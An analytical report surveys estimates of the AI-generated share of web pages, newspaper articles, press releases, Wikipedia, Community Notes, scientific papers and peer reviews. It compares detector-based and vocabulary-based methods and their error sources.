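Suppose *r* is 20%, *F* stays at 50%, and *S* starts at 10%. *S* is then 18% after one year, 24.4% after two and 29.5% after three. It keeps rising towards 50%, but the yearly gains shrink from 8 points to 6.4 and then 5.1. So Graphite's plateau is compatible with growth in the AI-generated share of existing pages, though it fits less easily with growth that speeds up.

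Putting both studies' figures for English pages into the formula gives a different *r* for each period. From February 2023 to January 2025, the AI share of existing English-only pages averaged about 9% and grew by 6.7 points a year, while Graphite's share of new articles averaged about 34%, which implies an *r* of about 27%. In the later period, the share of existing pages averaged about 24% and grew by 10.8 points a year, while half of new articles were AI-generated, which implies an *r* of about 42%. If all new pages were like Graphite's articles, the two studies would be consistent only if the web was replacing its pages about 1.5 times as fast in the later period.

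That could be partly true, since cheap text encourages people to publish more pages. Common Crawl also changed its crawling rules during these years to keep out link spam, which may have altered the mix of pages it collects. But there are other explanations that need no change in turnover:

- Pages that are not articles may be catching up. Small businesses may have started to use AI for service descriptions and home pages later than marketers used it for articles. Visokay and colleagues count all of these, and Graphite leaves them out.
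- Owners may be using AI to rewrite old pages. Such a page enters the share of existing pages as AI text, and in Graphite's series it can still count under its original publication date.
- AI editing may be spreading while wholesale generation stays level. An article in which a model reworded a few paragraphs can count for Visokay and colleagues, but not for Graphite.
- Open Pangram's false-positive rate may be rising. In Visokay and colleagues' pilot with a gradually changing rate, the estimated AI share fell late in the series instead of speeding up.

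Pew's data give some support to the faster growth. The share of .com pages that Pew Research Center flagged rose from 1.6% in the first half of 2023 to 3.8% a year later, 5.5% in 2025 and 9.4% in 2026. The last yearly increase is more than twice the one before it. These are raw flags, so Visokay and colleagues' statistical model did not produce the acceleration, though Open Pangram, which both teams used, could have.

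Counts of words and punctuation don't depend on a detector, but they give conflicting evidence about the trend. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, Pew found that a set of words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", appeared 25.7 times per 10,000 words in early 2024 and 26.0 times in 2026. Long dashes rose from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words over the same period. The steady word rate is consistent with Graphite's plateau, while the rise in dashes suggests continued growth. Newer models may use more dashes and fewer of the words that people learned to recognise, in which case neither measure is a good guide to the trend.

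The most likely explanation is that the AI share of new articles did level off at about half, and that other kinds of page are still catching up. This is a guess, because none of the four studies separately measures new pages that are not articles. The speed-up is less certain than the growth, which appears in the raw flags, the corrected estimates and the count of sites by He, Govindan and colleagues.

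### The forecast of 90% by 2026

The growth was much slower than one widely repeated forecast predicted. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes the estimate that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 to a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency. The report is probably *Facing reality? Law enforcement and the challenge of deepfakes*, by Europol's Innovation Lab, which a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) lists in its references with Graphite's two studies. It covers fake images, audio and video and what they mean for the police, so it is an odd source for a forecast about the whole web.

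The 90% forecast was far too high for web text. The highest of the four estimates is 50%, and it covers only new articles. The AI share of all existing pages could not have reached 90%. Based on Pew's figures, a little under 30% of English pages date from after ChatGPT's release, if pages with a date are typical, so the AI share would be under 30% even if AI had written all of them.

"Online content" could also mean images, videos and social media posts, and the four studies can't test the forecast for those. Common Crawl does not include pages behind a login or inside apps, and it lacks many large social platforms even where their posts are public. Visokay and colleagues also leave out any page with fewer than 500 characters of text, which excludes most individual posts and comments.

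## The AI-generated share of news and other public prose

The web figures count newspaper articles and shop listings alike, so they give little idea of how much news AI writes. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, by Jenna Russell and colleagues, audits newspapers separately. In summer 2025, 9.1% of the articles they collected contained AI text, according to Pangram's commercial detector. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others AI-written.

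### American newspapers

Russell and colleagues started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 that had a working news feed. Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, they checked each feed about twice a week and downloaded up to 50 recent articles each time, for a total of 186,507 articles.

Two of the eight authors, Emi and Spero, founded Pangram Labs, so the company had a stake in the result. False positives probably didn't inflate the 9.1% estimate much. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, or 0.1%, but those came from three national papers, and the formulaic copy in local papers might cause more mistakes. Any AI text that Pangram missed would make the estimate too low. GPTZero would have given a lower figure, since it labels as human some articles that Pangram labels as AI.

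| Articles | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |

Weather reports are easy to automate, but weather and science together make up less than 2% of the articles. They account for about 0.4 of the 9.1 percentage points, so nearly all the flagged articles are on other topics.

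The flagged share varies as much by owner as by topic. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and under 1% at Hearst. Some owners use AI mainly for one subject. At Advance Publications, which owns cleveland.com, Pangram flagged 81% of weather reports, and the company discloses that it uses AI for them. Boone uses AI more broadly. Pangram flagged 68% of its science and technology articles and 56% of its lifestyle articles. A few papers publicly acknowledge drafting with AI. Pew Research Center mentions Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, whose editor said an applicant withdrew from a fellowship after learning it involved no writing.

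Most of the articles in other languages come from Spanish-language newspapers in the United States, which may translate English stories by machine. Russell and colleagues tested whether this could explain the 31% by having GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation into Spanish changed Pangram's label from human to AI for 4 articles and from AI to human for 32. Machine translation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless the newspapers use tools that behave very differently from GPT-4.1. The test also shows that Pangram usually labels a machine-translated human article as human, even though a model generated almost every word.

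### Opinion pages

Russell and colleagues also collected 44,803 opinion articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 0.1% of those from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025. Between June and September 2025 it flagged 4.56% of opinion articles and 0.71% of the same papers' news articles. The gap was widest at the *Washington Post* (5.5% against 0.55%) and narrowest at the *New York Times* (2.9% against 1.8%).

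Guest contributors account for most of the difference. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while Pangram flagged under 0.5% of the work of veteran columnists. These contributors write outside the newsroom, and editors may know little about how guests produced their drafts.

About 86% of the flagged opinion articles were labeled mixed, which covers very different ways of writing. Futurism's Frank Landymore gives the example of Kate Gilgan, whose essay in the *New York Times* column "Modern Love" struck some readers as AI prose. She told *The Atlantic* that she hadn't pasted in any machine text but had asked chatbots for "inspiration and guidance and correction". A detector can't verify an account like hers, because an author who accepts many suggestions one at a time may end up with the same wording as one who pastes in a paragraph.

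### Disclosure and factual errors

Readers usually have no way of knowing that an article involved AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 7 authors and 12 publishers disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two banned AI content outright.

The team also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human. They found at least one false or invented claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. The errors included made-up quotations and wrong statistics. One article about a newspaper's own history stated that the paper printed five days a week, when it prints two.

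This is good evidence that editors often publish AI drafts without checking them. It is weaker evidence that AI caused all of the extra errors, because the audit does not report matching the two groups by newspaper or topic. A newspaper with too few staff to check an AI draft would probably also make more mistakes in its human-written articles.

### Newer figures and other countries

The audit has a public dashboard. According to the June 2026 entry in AI News Audit's *Updates*, the team has added articles published up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram. The entry gives no new overall share, so the 9.1% figure still describes summer 2025.

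CNews' *Почти каждая пятая статья в российских СМИ имеет признаки ИИ-генерации* ("Almost one in five articles in Russian media shows signs of AI generation", 2026) reports research by Kirill Pshinnik, a co-founder of the online university Zerocoder, which supplied the results to the news site. Pshinnik ran two open detectors on about 254,600 articles that 174 outlets published between 2020 and mid-2026, and counted an article as AI-generated if its two scores averaged at least 0.5. The share counted as AI-generated was below 0.1% until the end of 2022, then rose to 5.7% in late 2024, 14% in late 2025 and 18% in the second quarter of 2026.

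The trend is more reliable than the level. In the latest quarter, one of the index's two detectors flagged 14% of articles and the other 23%. A third, from the Russian bank Sber, flagged 8.3%, but Pshinnik left it out of his index because it has become worse at recognising text from new models. He did not calibrate the 0.5 cut-off on Russian news. Another 27% of articles, up from 1.7%, showed some signs of AI but scored below the cut-off, and he suspects that people wrote these and edited them with a model. If that 27% also holds for the latest quarter, counting these articles would raise the share from 18% to 45%.

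In mid-2025, when the American audit took place, the Russian share was between 11% and 14%. This doesn't show that Russian papers used AI more than American ones, since Pshinnik excluded short news items and used different detectors. The pattern by type of outlet also differed from the American one, so small papers evidently don't use AI more in every country. In Russia, specialist, lifestyle and large regional outlets had the highest share (23%), followed by national outlets (10%) and then city and niche outlets (7.9%).

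Pshinnik also found that the flagged articles had less than half as many direct quotations as human-written ones. At outlets where AI wrote more than 20% of articles, the number of experts per thousand words fell by 22% from its 2020–2022 level, while it rose by 6% at outlets with almost no AI text. He presents this as a correlation. Outlets that were already cutting reporting may have been the quickest to adopt AI.

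For most other countries, the evidence is about vocabulary. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared human news texts with GPT-4.1's continuations to find the words the model overuses in each language. Those words have since become more common in real news, while a matched set of ordinary words has not. This suggests that the change extends well beyond the United States and Russia, but it doesn't measure the AI-generated share, and journalists who picked up the words from reading AI prose would produce the same result.

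### What a national average hides

Few newspapers have an AI share close to the national average. Among American papers with a circulation below 100,000, the median share was 2.9%, but a minority with very high shares pulled the mean up to 8.5%. The median for larger papers was 1.75%, so a typical small paper uses little more AI than a typical large one. The gap between 9.3% for small papers and 1.7% for large ones comes mostly from a subset of small papers. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the audit, about 4%, had any flagged article.

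The Russian outlets show the same pattern. Nearly half had an AI share below 5%, and one in five had a share above 30%.

Suppose ten towns have one newspaper each, and AI text appears in 2% of articles in seven of the papers and 26% in the other three. The average is 9.2%, close to the American figure, but none of the papers has a share near that. If the average later rose to 14%, two more papers could have switched to heavy use, or all ten could be using AI slightly more, and the average alone wouldn't show which.

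Chain ownership makes sudden jumps more likely, since one company's decision can change AI use at dozens of papers at once. It also makes the average sensitive to which papers a study includes. Russell and colleagues could not include most of the sites on their original list, and nobody knows whether those papers use more or less AI than the ones included. An average over articles also gives a story in a village weekly the same weight as a story with a million readers.

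### Press releases and other institutional prose

Some AI text reaches newspapers through the people they quote. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram separately on the longer quotations in about 30,500 articles. Of those that Pangram otherwise labelled human, 3.4% contained at least one quotation that it flagged. One flagged quotation, in the *Calexico Chronicle*, was about a grant for shaded school grounds, and the school's representatives had probably sent it to the reporter as a prepared statement.

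Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the mixture model they had developed for peer reviews to institutional prose. They estimated that by late 2024, AI accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases on three American distribution sites, about 18% in consumer complaints about financial companies, and about 14% in United Nations press releases. In LinkedIn job advertisements, the share was about 10% for small firms and lower for large ones.

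Pangram's *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text in June 2026, roughly twice the rate a year earlier.

The figures of 24% in 2024 and 48% in 2026 measure different things, so they don't show that the share doubled. Pangram's figure is the share of releases that contain any AI text, while the mixture model estimates the share of sentences and barely detects light editing. The doubling within Pangram's own data is better evidence of growth, though Pangram sells AI detection.

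### Wikipedia

Software was writing Wikipedia articles long before language models could. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of this practice, describes how the encyclopedia's first bot turned American census results into articles. Programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated over a million in the Egyptian Arabic edition. These articles are automated but not AI-generated, so a study that counted every article not written by a person would report a share above 50% in some editions, even if none of the text came from a language model.

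Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged over 5% of English articles created in August 2024, and lower shares of German, French and Italian ones. If the detectors missed nothing, correcting for the 1% error rate leaves about 4% of new English articles. The share of all existing articles must have been far smaller, since most of them predate ChatGPT. The estimate is also two years old, so it is weak evidence about Wikipedia in 2026.

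### Community Notes on X

Volunteers on the social network X write Community Notes, which are short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let approved programs submit notes through a dedicated interface. X's public data marks the accounts that use this interface, so anyone can count their notes without an AI-text detector.

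The AI share of Community Notes on X rose very quickly. *@Grok is this true*, from Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reports that AI contributors wrote an average of 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator's data page, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of 58.8% on 5 May, including notes that AI starts and people then refine.

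Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these programs, which their team at SpaceXAI built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of the notes that contributors proposed and 52% of those that X showed widely, and its notes received 55% of the views. The team was describing its own product, but the independent counts are about the same.

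When the total is growing, AI can write more than half of it without human output halving. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes shown each day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If AI wrote between 52% and 59% of them at the end of that period, human output would have fallen by between 11% and 24%, and most of the AI notes would have added to human notes rather than replaced them. The team also found that no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a helpful note.

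The count includes almost no false positives, but it misses people who have a chatbot draft a note and then paste it into the ordinary form. It works this well because programs must register before using the interface. Newspapers have no such requirement, and a count that relied on authors' disclosure would have found only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked.

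## The AI-generated share of scientific papers

Scientists rarely disclose that they used AI to write a paper, so researchers estimate the share from wording. The newest estimates are that AI-assisted writing appears in 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*) and 87% of astronomy papers from the first half of 2026 (Saad and Ting 2026, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*). Both figures count any paper with traces of AI use, even if the authors only used it to correct their English, so the share of papers that a model mostly wrote is smaller.

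### Estimates since 2024

Estimates for 2024 were far lower. Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts were AI-assisted, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers that year in PubMed alone. Liang and colleagues applied their mixture model to more than 1.1 million papers from Nature journals and from arXiv and bioRxiv, which host preprints (papers posted before journals publish them), according to *AI in transplantation*, a 2026 journal editorial. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reports that by September 2024 the AI share had reached up to 22% in computer science preprints and 9% in Nature journals.

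Gray also made a new estimate for all fields by counting papers in the Dimensions database whose full text contained at least two of eight words, including "crucial", "pivotal" and "valuable". Gray assumed that without language models the count would have kept growing at the fastest yearly rate seen from 2017 to 2022, which gives 849,000 papers for 2024. The actual count was 1.58 million, and the surplus of 731,000 is 12.2% of the year's papers. As a check, Gray ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow" and found almost no surplus. After comparing this result with earlier studies, Gray concluded that around 10% of papers from 2024, or slightly more, show signs of AI use.

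Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, studied preprints after arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI text in them. They ran Pangram and the mixture model on titles and abstracts. For computer science in 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of review papers and 23.3% of other papers, while the mixture model gave 28.2% and 18.9%. Because there were far fewer reviews, Pangram flagged only about 4,800 of them, compared with about 26,800 other papers.

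| Study | Papers | Period | Method | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Excess vocabulary | At least 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts on arXiv | September 2024 | Mixture model | Up to 22% |
| Liang and colleagues | Abstracts in Nature journals | September 2024 | Mixture model | 9% |
| Gray | Full papers in all fields | 2024 | Excess vocabulary | 12% |
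| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science abstracts on arXiv, without reviews | 2025 | Pangram | 23% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | Excess vocabulary, adjusted | 89% |
| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers | January to June 2026 | Marker words per word of text | 87% |

Growth over time explains some of this spread. Saad and Ting's estimate for astronomy rose from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for full biomedical papers rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. But growth cannot explain why the estimates for 2024 alone range from 9% to 52%.

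### Why estimates for the same year differ

Two members of Holzwarth's team also worked on the original excess-vocabulary study, and their new method raises the estimate for 2024 biomedical abstracts to 31%. The old method reported only the excess, which misses every AI-assisted abstract that would have contained the marker word anyway. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, 17 points above the 33% predicted by the earlier trend. Without AI, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word, and 17 is 25% of 67, so at least 25% of abstracts must have been AI-assisted. This calculation is the correction formula with sensitivity set to 1, which assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word.

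No single word has a sensitivity close to 1, so Holzwarth and colleagues searched for groups of words. They ranked 379 marker words by frequency, tried 19 cut-offs for how common a word could be, and kept the group that gave the highest estimate. The best groups contain so many words that nearly every AI-assisted text should include at least one of them.

The weakness of this approach is that nearly every human-written text also contains a word from the list. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained one, and by 2025 the figure was 96%. If the expected figure without AI was also 92%, the formula gives (96 − 92) / (100 − 92), or 50%. If it was 94%, the formula gives (96 − 94) / (100 − 94), or 33%. A two-point error in the expected figure here changes the estimate by 17 points.

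Saad and Ting found a more serious problem when they applied the method to ten ordinary astronomy words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect models to favour. It estimated from these words that 51% of the papers were AI-assisted, compared with 47% from real marker words. This happened because papers got longer. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers, and its estimates were always within two percentage points of the true share. However, they gave it the correct human word frequencies, so the test could not reveal errors caused by papers getting longer.

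Biomedical papers may not have grown longer as fast. Holzwarth and colleagues also repeated the calculation on a random 255-word passage from each part of every paper, so that length could not affect the result.

| Part of the paper | Whole part, December 2025 | Random 255 words, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
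| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All sections except the abstract | 89% | 40% |

About two-thirds of the passages from Discussion sections show signs of AI, so at least two-thirds of biomedical papers from December 2025 probably involved a model somewhere. The figure of 89% is less certain. The share in the last row also depends heavily on the unit, since it is 89% of papers but 40% of 255-word passages.

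Saad and Ting avoid the length problem by counting how often marker words appear per word of text. They take the human rate from papers before 2020 and the AI-assisted rate from 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model. By 2025, marker words were 2.6 times as common as before 2020. If they are 3.6 times as common in AI-assisted papers as in pre-2020 papers, which is within the range Saad and Ting measured, the AI-assisted share is (2.6 − 1) / (3.6 − 1), or about 62%.

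Their full model gives 54%, because it assumes that people's own use of these words would have kept rising as it did before 2020. If the model instead assumed that the rise stopped in 2020, the estimate would be 80%. The lowest estimate from any version of the model is 36%.

The estimate for 2026 relies even more on the papers with disclosures. AI-assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as human papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026, so the two kinds of paper have become harder to separate. Relying on disclosures causes little error if authors who disclose AI use are typical of all AI users. The 2025 estimate would be 22 points too low if they use marker words twice as heavily as AI users who don't disclose, and 4 points too high if they use them half as heavily.

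Elazar and Antoniak's detector figures are lower than the newest vocabulary estimates partly because Pangram is meant to find text that a model wrote or heavily rewrote. The figures also depend on which part of the paper the detector reads. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them, which lowered the 2025 shares to 26% of review papers and 16% of other papers. Authors evidently use AI more for abstracts than for the rest of the paper. The full-text shares are minimums, because the check missed any papers with a human abstract and an AI-written body.

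### Differences between fields, countries and authors

Gray compared 2024 with 2016–2022 and found that papers with two marker words had become 3.7 times as common in engineering and 2.9 times as common in computer science, but only 1.3 times as common in philosophy, history and law. Gray suggests that humanities researchers may resist AI because their arguments depend on the writing itself, whereas an engineering paper mainly reports results. Slow publishing could also keep the humanities figures low, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because mathematics is slow to publish and still has a high rate.

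Published papers also lag preprints in AI share because they appear longer after they are written. A preprint may be a few weeks old when it appears, while a journal article was often finished six to twelve months earlier. If the true share rises by 34 points a year, as Saad and Ting estimate for astronomy between 2024 and 2025, papers with a nine-month delay will show a share about 25 points lower than preprints from the same month. Nature journals also have stricter editors than most, who may discourage AI use or remove its traces.

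Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean and 82% of Chinese biomedical papers were AI-assisted in 2025, compared with 39% of American and 28% of British ones. The American and British estimates are less reliable because most papers from those countries already contained marker words before ChatGPT.

In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture model to more than two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024 and found a smaller gap. The estimated share of AI sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. Subtracting the starting figures as errors, since they predate ChatGPT, leaves increases of 15.5 and 11.4 points. Increases tended to be larger in countries where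 adults speak less English, with a correlation of −0.65.

Liu and colleagues also found that among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, AI use grew faster for those with fewer publications or citations, those with fewer than 15 years of publishing, and those at lower-ranked institutions. Among first authors, who usually write the draft, country mattered more than publications, citations or seniority. In non-English-speaking countries, senior and junior first authors increased their use by about the same amount. These patterns fit the idea that people adopt AI where writing in English is hardest for them. But the data use the country of the author's institution, so a native English speaker working in Beijing counts as a researcher from a non-English-speaking country.

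### What researchers say about their own use

Surveys offer a check that does not depend on the wording of papers. Holzwarth and colleagues compared ten surveys with their own estimates. In four surveys from 2023, between 20% and 27% of researchers said they used AI for writing tasks. In early 2024 the share ranged from 8% to 50%, depending on the question and the group surveyed. By mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley used AI for help with writing. The estimated share of full biomedical papers with AI-assisted writing was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025.

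Surveys count researchers and the estimates count papers, so their results aren't directly comparable, even though they appear to agree. If 30% of researchers used AI on every paper they worked on, and each paper had four randomly chosen authors who all edited the text, AI would be involved in 76% of papers (1 − 0.7⁴). On the other hand, a researcher who answers "yes" may have used AI on only one paper out of ten. The Wiley survey was also small, with 341 to 557 people answering each question.

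If the detected share is higher than surveys suggest, the cause could be AI use by co-authors, researchers who hide their use, or a method that counts changes in human vocabulary as signs of AI. If the share is lower, researchers may be using AI for light corrections that leave no trace, or deleting words they know are typical of models. Early estimates such as Kobak and colleagues' 13.5% were below most survey results, as expected of a lower bound.

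The mismatch between signs of AI use and formal disclosure is much larger. Saad and Ting found a statement of AI use in 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025, or about one for every 66 papers with signs of AI. Gray found 1,551 disclosures among about 2.6 million articles from 2024. Most of the undisclosed use breaks no rule, since many publishers do not require authors to disclose using AI for copy-editing.

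Gray concludes that authors are more willing to admit to using AI for editing than for drafting. In one study, about 80% of disclosures were for proofreading or editing and 3.5% for generating text, a ratio of about 23 to 1. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, 28% of researchers had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. If Gray is right, Saad and Ting's disclosed papers may be a poor guide to how papers look when a model wrote the first draft.

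### Output and quality

Liu and colleagues followed scientists who published both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that those whose AI use grew the most also published slightly more. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of AI sentences went with about a quarter of a paper more over two years among first authors, and about a third of a paper more among corresponding authors. This does not show that AI made them more productive. First authors who had recently published a lot also increased their AI use more, so busy researchers may be more likely to want the help.

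Well-written English used to be weak evidence of a good paper, because it took skill, time or money to produce. Anyone can now produce it with a language model, so it is probably even weaker evidence than before. Gray's citation data are consistent with this. Between 2016 and 2022, about 14% of papers with two marker words in their title, abstract or keywords were among the most-cited tenth of papers. In 2023 the figure fell to 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected for papers overall. Gray warns against drawing firm conclusions, because AI-assisted papers became more common during 2023 and those from later in the year had less time to collect citations.

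Gray cites studies that found more "hype words" and lower readability in abstracts with marker words. They also found that papers containing marker words were retracted perhaps almost twice as often as other papers. Companies that sell fake research may be heavy users of AI, which would raise the retraction rate even if AI did not harm honest papers.

Invented references are a more direct sign of unchecked AI output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, counted references that match no existing work and compared the count with earlier years. They estimate that four collections of papers gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. These were spread thinly over many papers, so a few fraudulent authors cannot account for them.

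Subfields with more AI-assisted writing also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. However, invented references began to rise well after AI-assisted writing did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when AI tools started to search for sources and insert citations themselves. Using AI to polish a finished paper probably does not carry the same risk.

### The position papers that NeurIPS rejected

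NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Its 2026 rules required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. According to NeurIPS (2026), the organisers used Pangram to enforce the rule. They rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for proof of compliance for another 123.

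Pangram divides a paper into passages, called windows, and flags each one it rates as at least 75% likely to contain AI text. The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. With the standard windows of 250 to 350 words, 273 submissions scored 100%. The organisers worried that a few AI sentences could cause Pangram to flag a long window, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

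The organisers combined the score with other evidence about the authors.

| Score with 100-word windows | Other evidence required | Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors said they had not used AI, or made no statement | Rejected | 22 |
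| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for proof | 123 |

Authors in the last group could submit a version history covering the paper before and after AI edited it, with an analysis showing that the edits added no new substance.

These cut-offs miss some AI papers. The organisers had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and only seven scored 90% or more with 100-word windows. The share of papers that broke the rule was therefore probably higher than the 18.4% that NeurIPS was willing to reject.

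An error rate for single passages is a poor guide to the error rate for whole papers. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of human-written peer reviews as AI after a model had polished them. Those reviews were about 350 words long, so most filled a single window. If an author polishes a 20-window paper with a model, and Pangram wrongly flags each window independently with a probability of 3%, the chance that it flags at least ten windows is less than one in ten billion.

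But the errors may not be independent, because the same person wrote every window. If instead 3% of authors have a style that makes Pangram flag everything they polish, the error rate per window is still 3%, but 3% of polished papers would wrongly score 100%. If all 969 submissions were human papers that a model had polished, that would be 29 false accusations. Saha and colleagues say that their short reviews provide no evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

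The organisers' own tests provide only limited evidence. Pangram gave none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference a score of 50% or more, so an unusual human style alone rarely causes a false positive. But those papers predate ChatGPT, so none had been polished with it. To test polishing, the organisers had GPT-5.5 edit ten 100-word passages, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. With only ten passages, the true error rate could still be as high as a quarter.

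Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that wrong flags can outnumber correct ones when few people break a rule. This applies less to the position papers, because heavy AI use was common among them. With the standard windows, 70.5% of the 2026 submissions scored at least 50%, up from 28.5% a year earlier, so most of the rejected papers probably contained a lot of AI-generated or heavily AI-edited text. In another NeurIPS track, for datasets and evaluations, the share scoring at least 50% rose from 5.6% to 43.7%.

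The score cannot show whether the authors worked out the argument themselves before a model reworded it. The organisers accept that responsible and irresponsible authors often look the same. They decided that authors who use AI extensively should keep records showing they used it responsibly, instead of leaving reviewers to work it out.

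## The AI-generated share of peer reviews

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. AI-generated reviews matter because authors and editors treat a review as an expert's own judgement, and could get a model's opinion themselves in a minute.

The best-known figure is that AI generated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. Another detector, run on a sample of the same reviews, puts the share at 5%.

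### Growth since 2023

Liang and colleagues applied their mixture model to reviews for four conferences: ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023, EMNLP 2023 and CoRL 2023. They estimated that a language model had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The reviews date from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, so the range is now mostly of historical interest.

To measure a longer trend, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained one detector on ICLR reviews and another on *Nature Communications* reviews. The training data for both included human reviews from 2021 and reviews written by a DeepSeek model. Shen and Wang then ran the detectors, unchanged, on samples of reviews from later years.

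| Year | ICLR reviews labelled AI | *Nature Communications* reviews labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.35% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

The journal lags the conference by more than it appears to in the table. ICLR reviewers write reviews in the autumn before the conference, so the 20% is for late 2024, while the journal's 12.3% is for all of 2025.

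The detectors rarely flag human reviews as AI-generated. Of the 3,824 reviews for ICLR 2022 and 2023, which predate ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged only 2. The journal samples are small, though. The 12.3% figure comes from 50 of 406 reviews, so its margin of error is about three points either way. All the AI training examples came from one model and one prompt, so the detectors may miss reviews written with other models. Shen and Wang think their figures understate AI assistance, and they cite a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half had used AI tools while reviewing.

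### The 21% at ICLR 2026

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of some oddly wordy reviews of his papers and offered a reward to anyone who would scan the ICLR 2026 submissions for AI text. Pangram took up the offer and screened 75,800 reviews, according to *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), Slashdot's repost of a *Nature* news report. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 of the reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half had some AI involvement.

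As a control, Pangram ran the same detector, EditLens, on ICLR reviews from 2022. It wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated, so errors on unaided human writing can't explain the 21%. The control predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how the detector labels human reviews polished with AI. These were probably common by 2026, since ICLR allows reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar.

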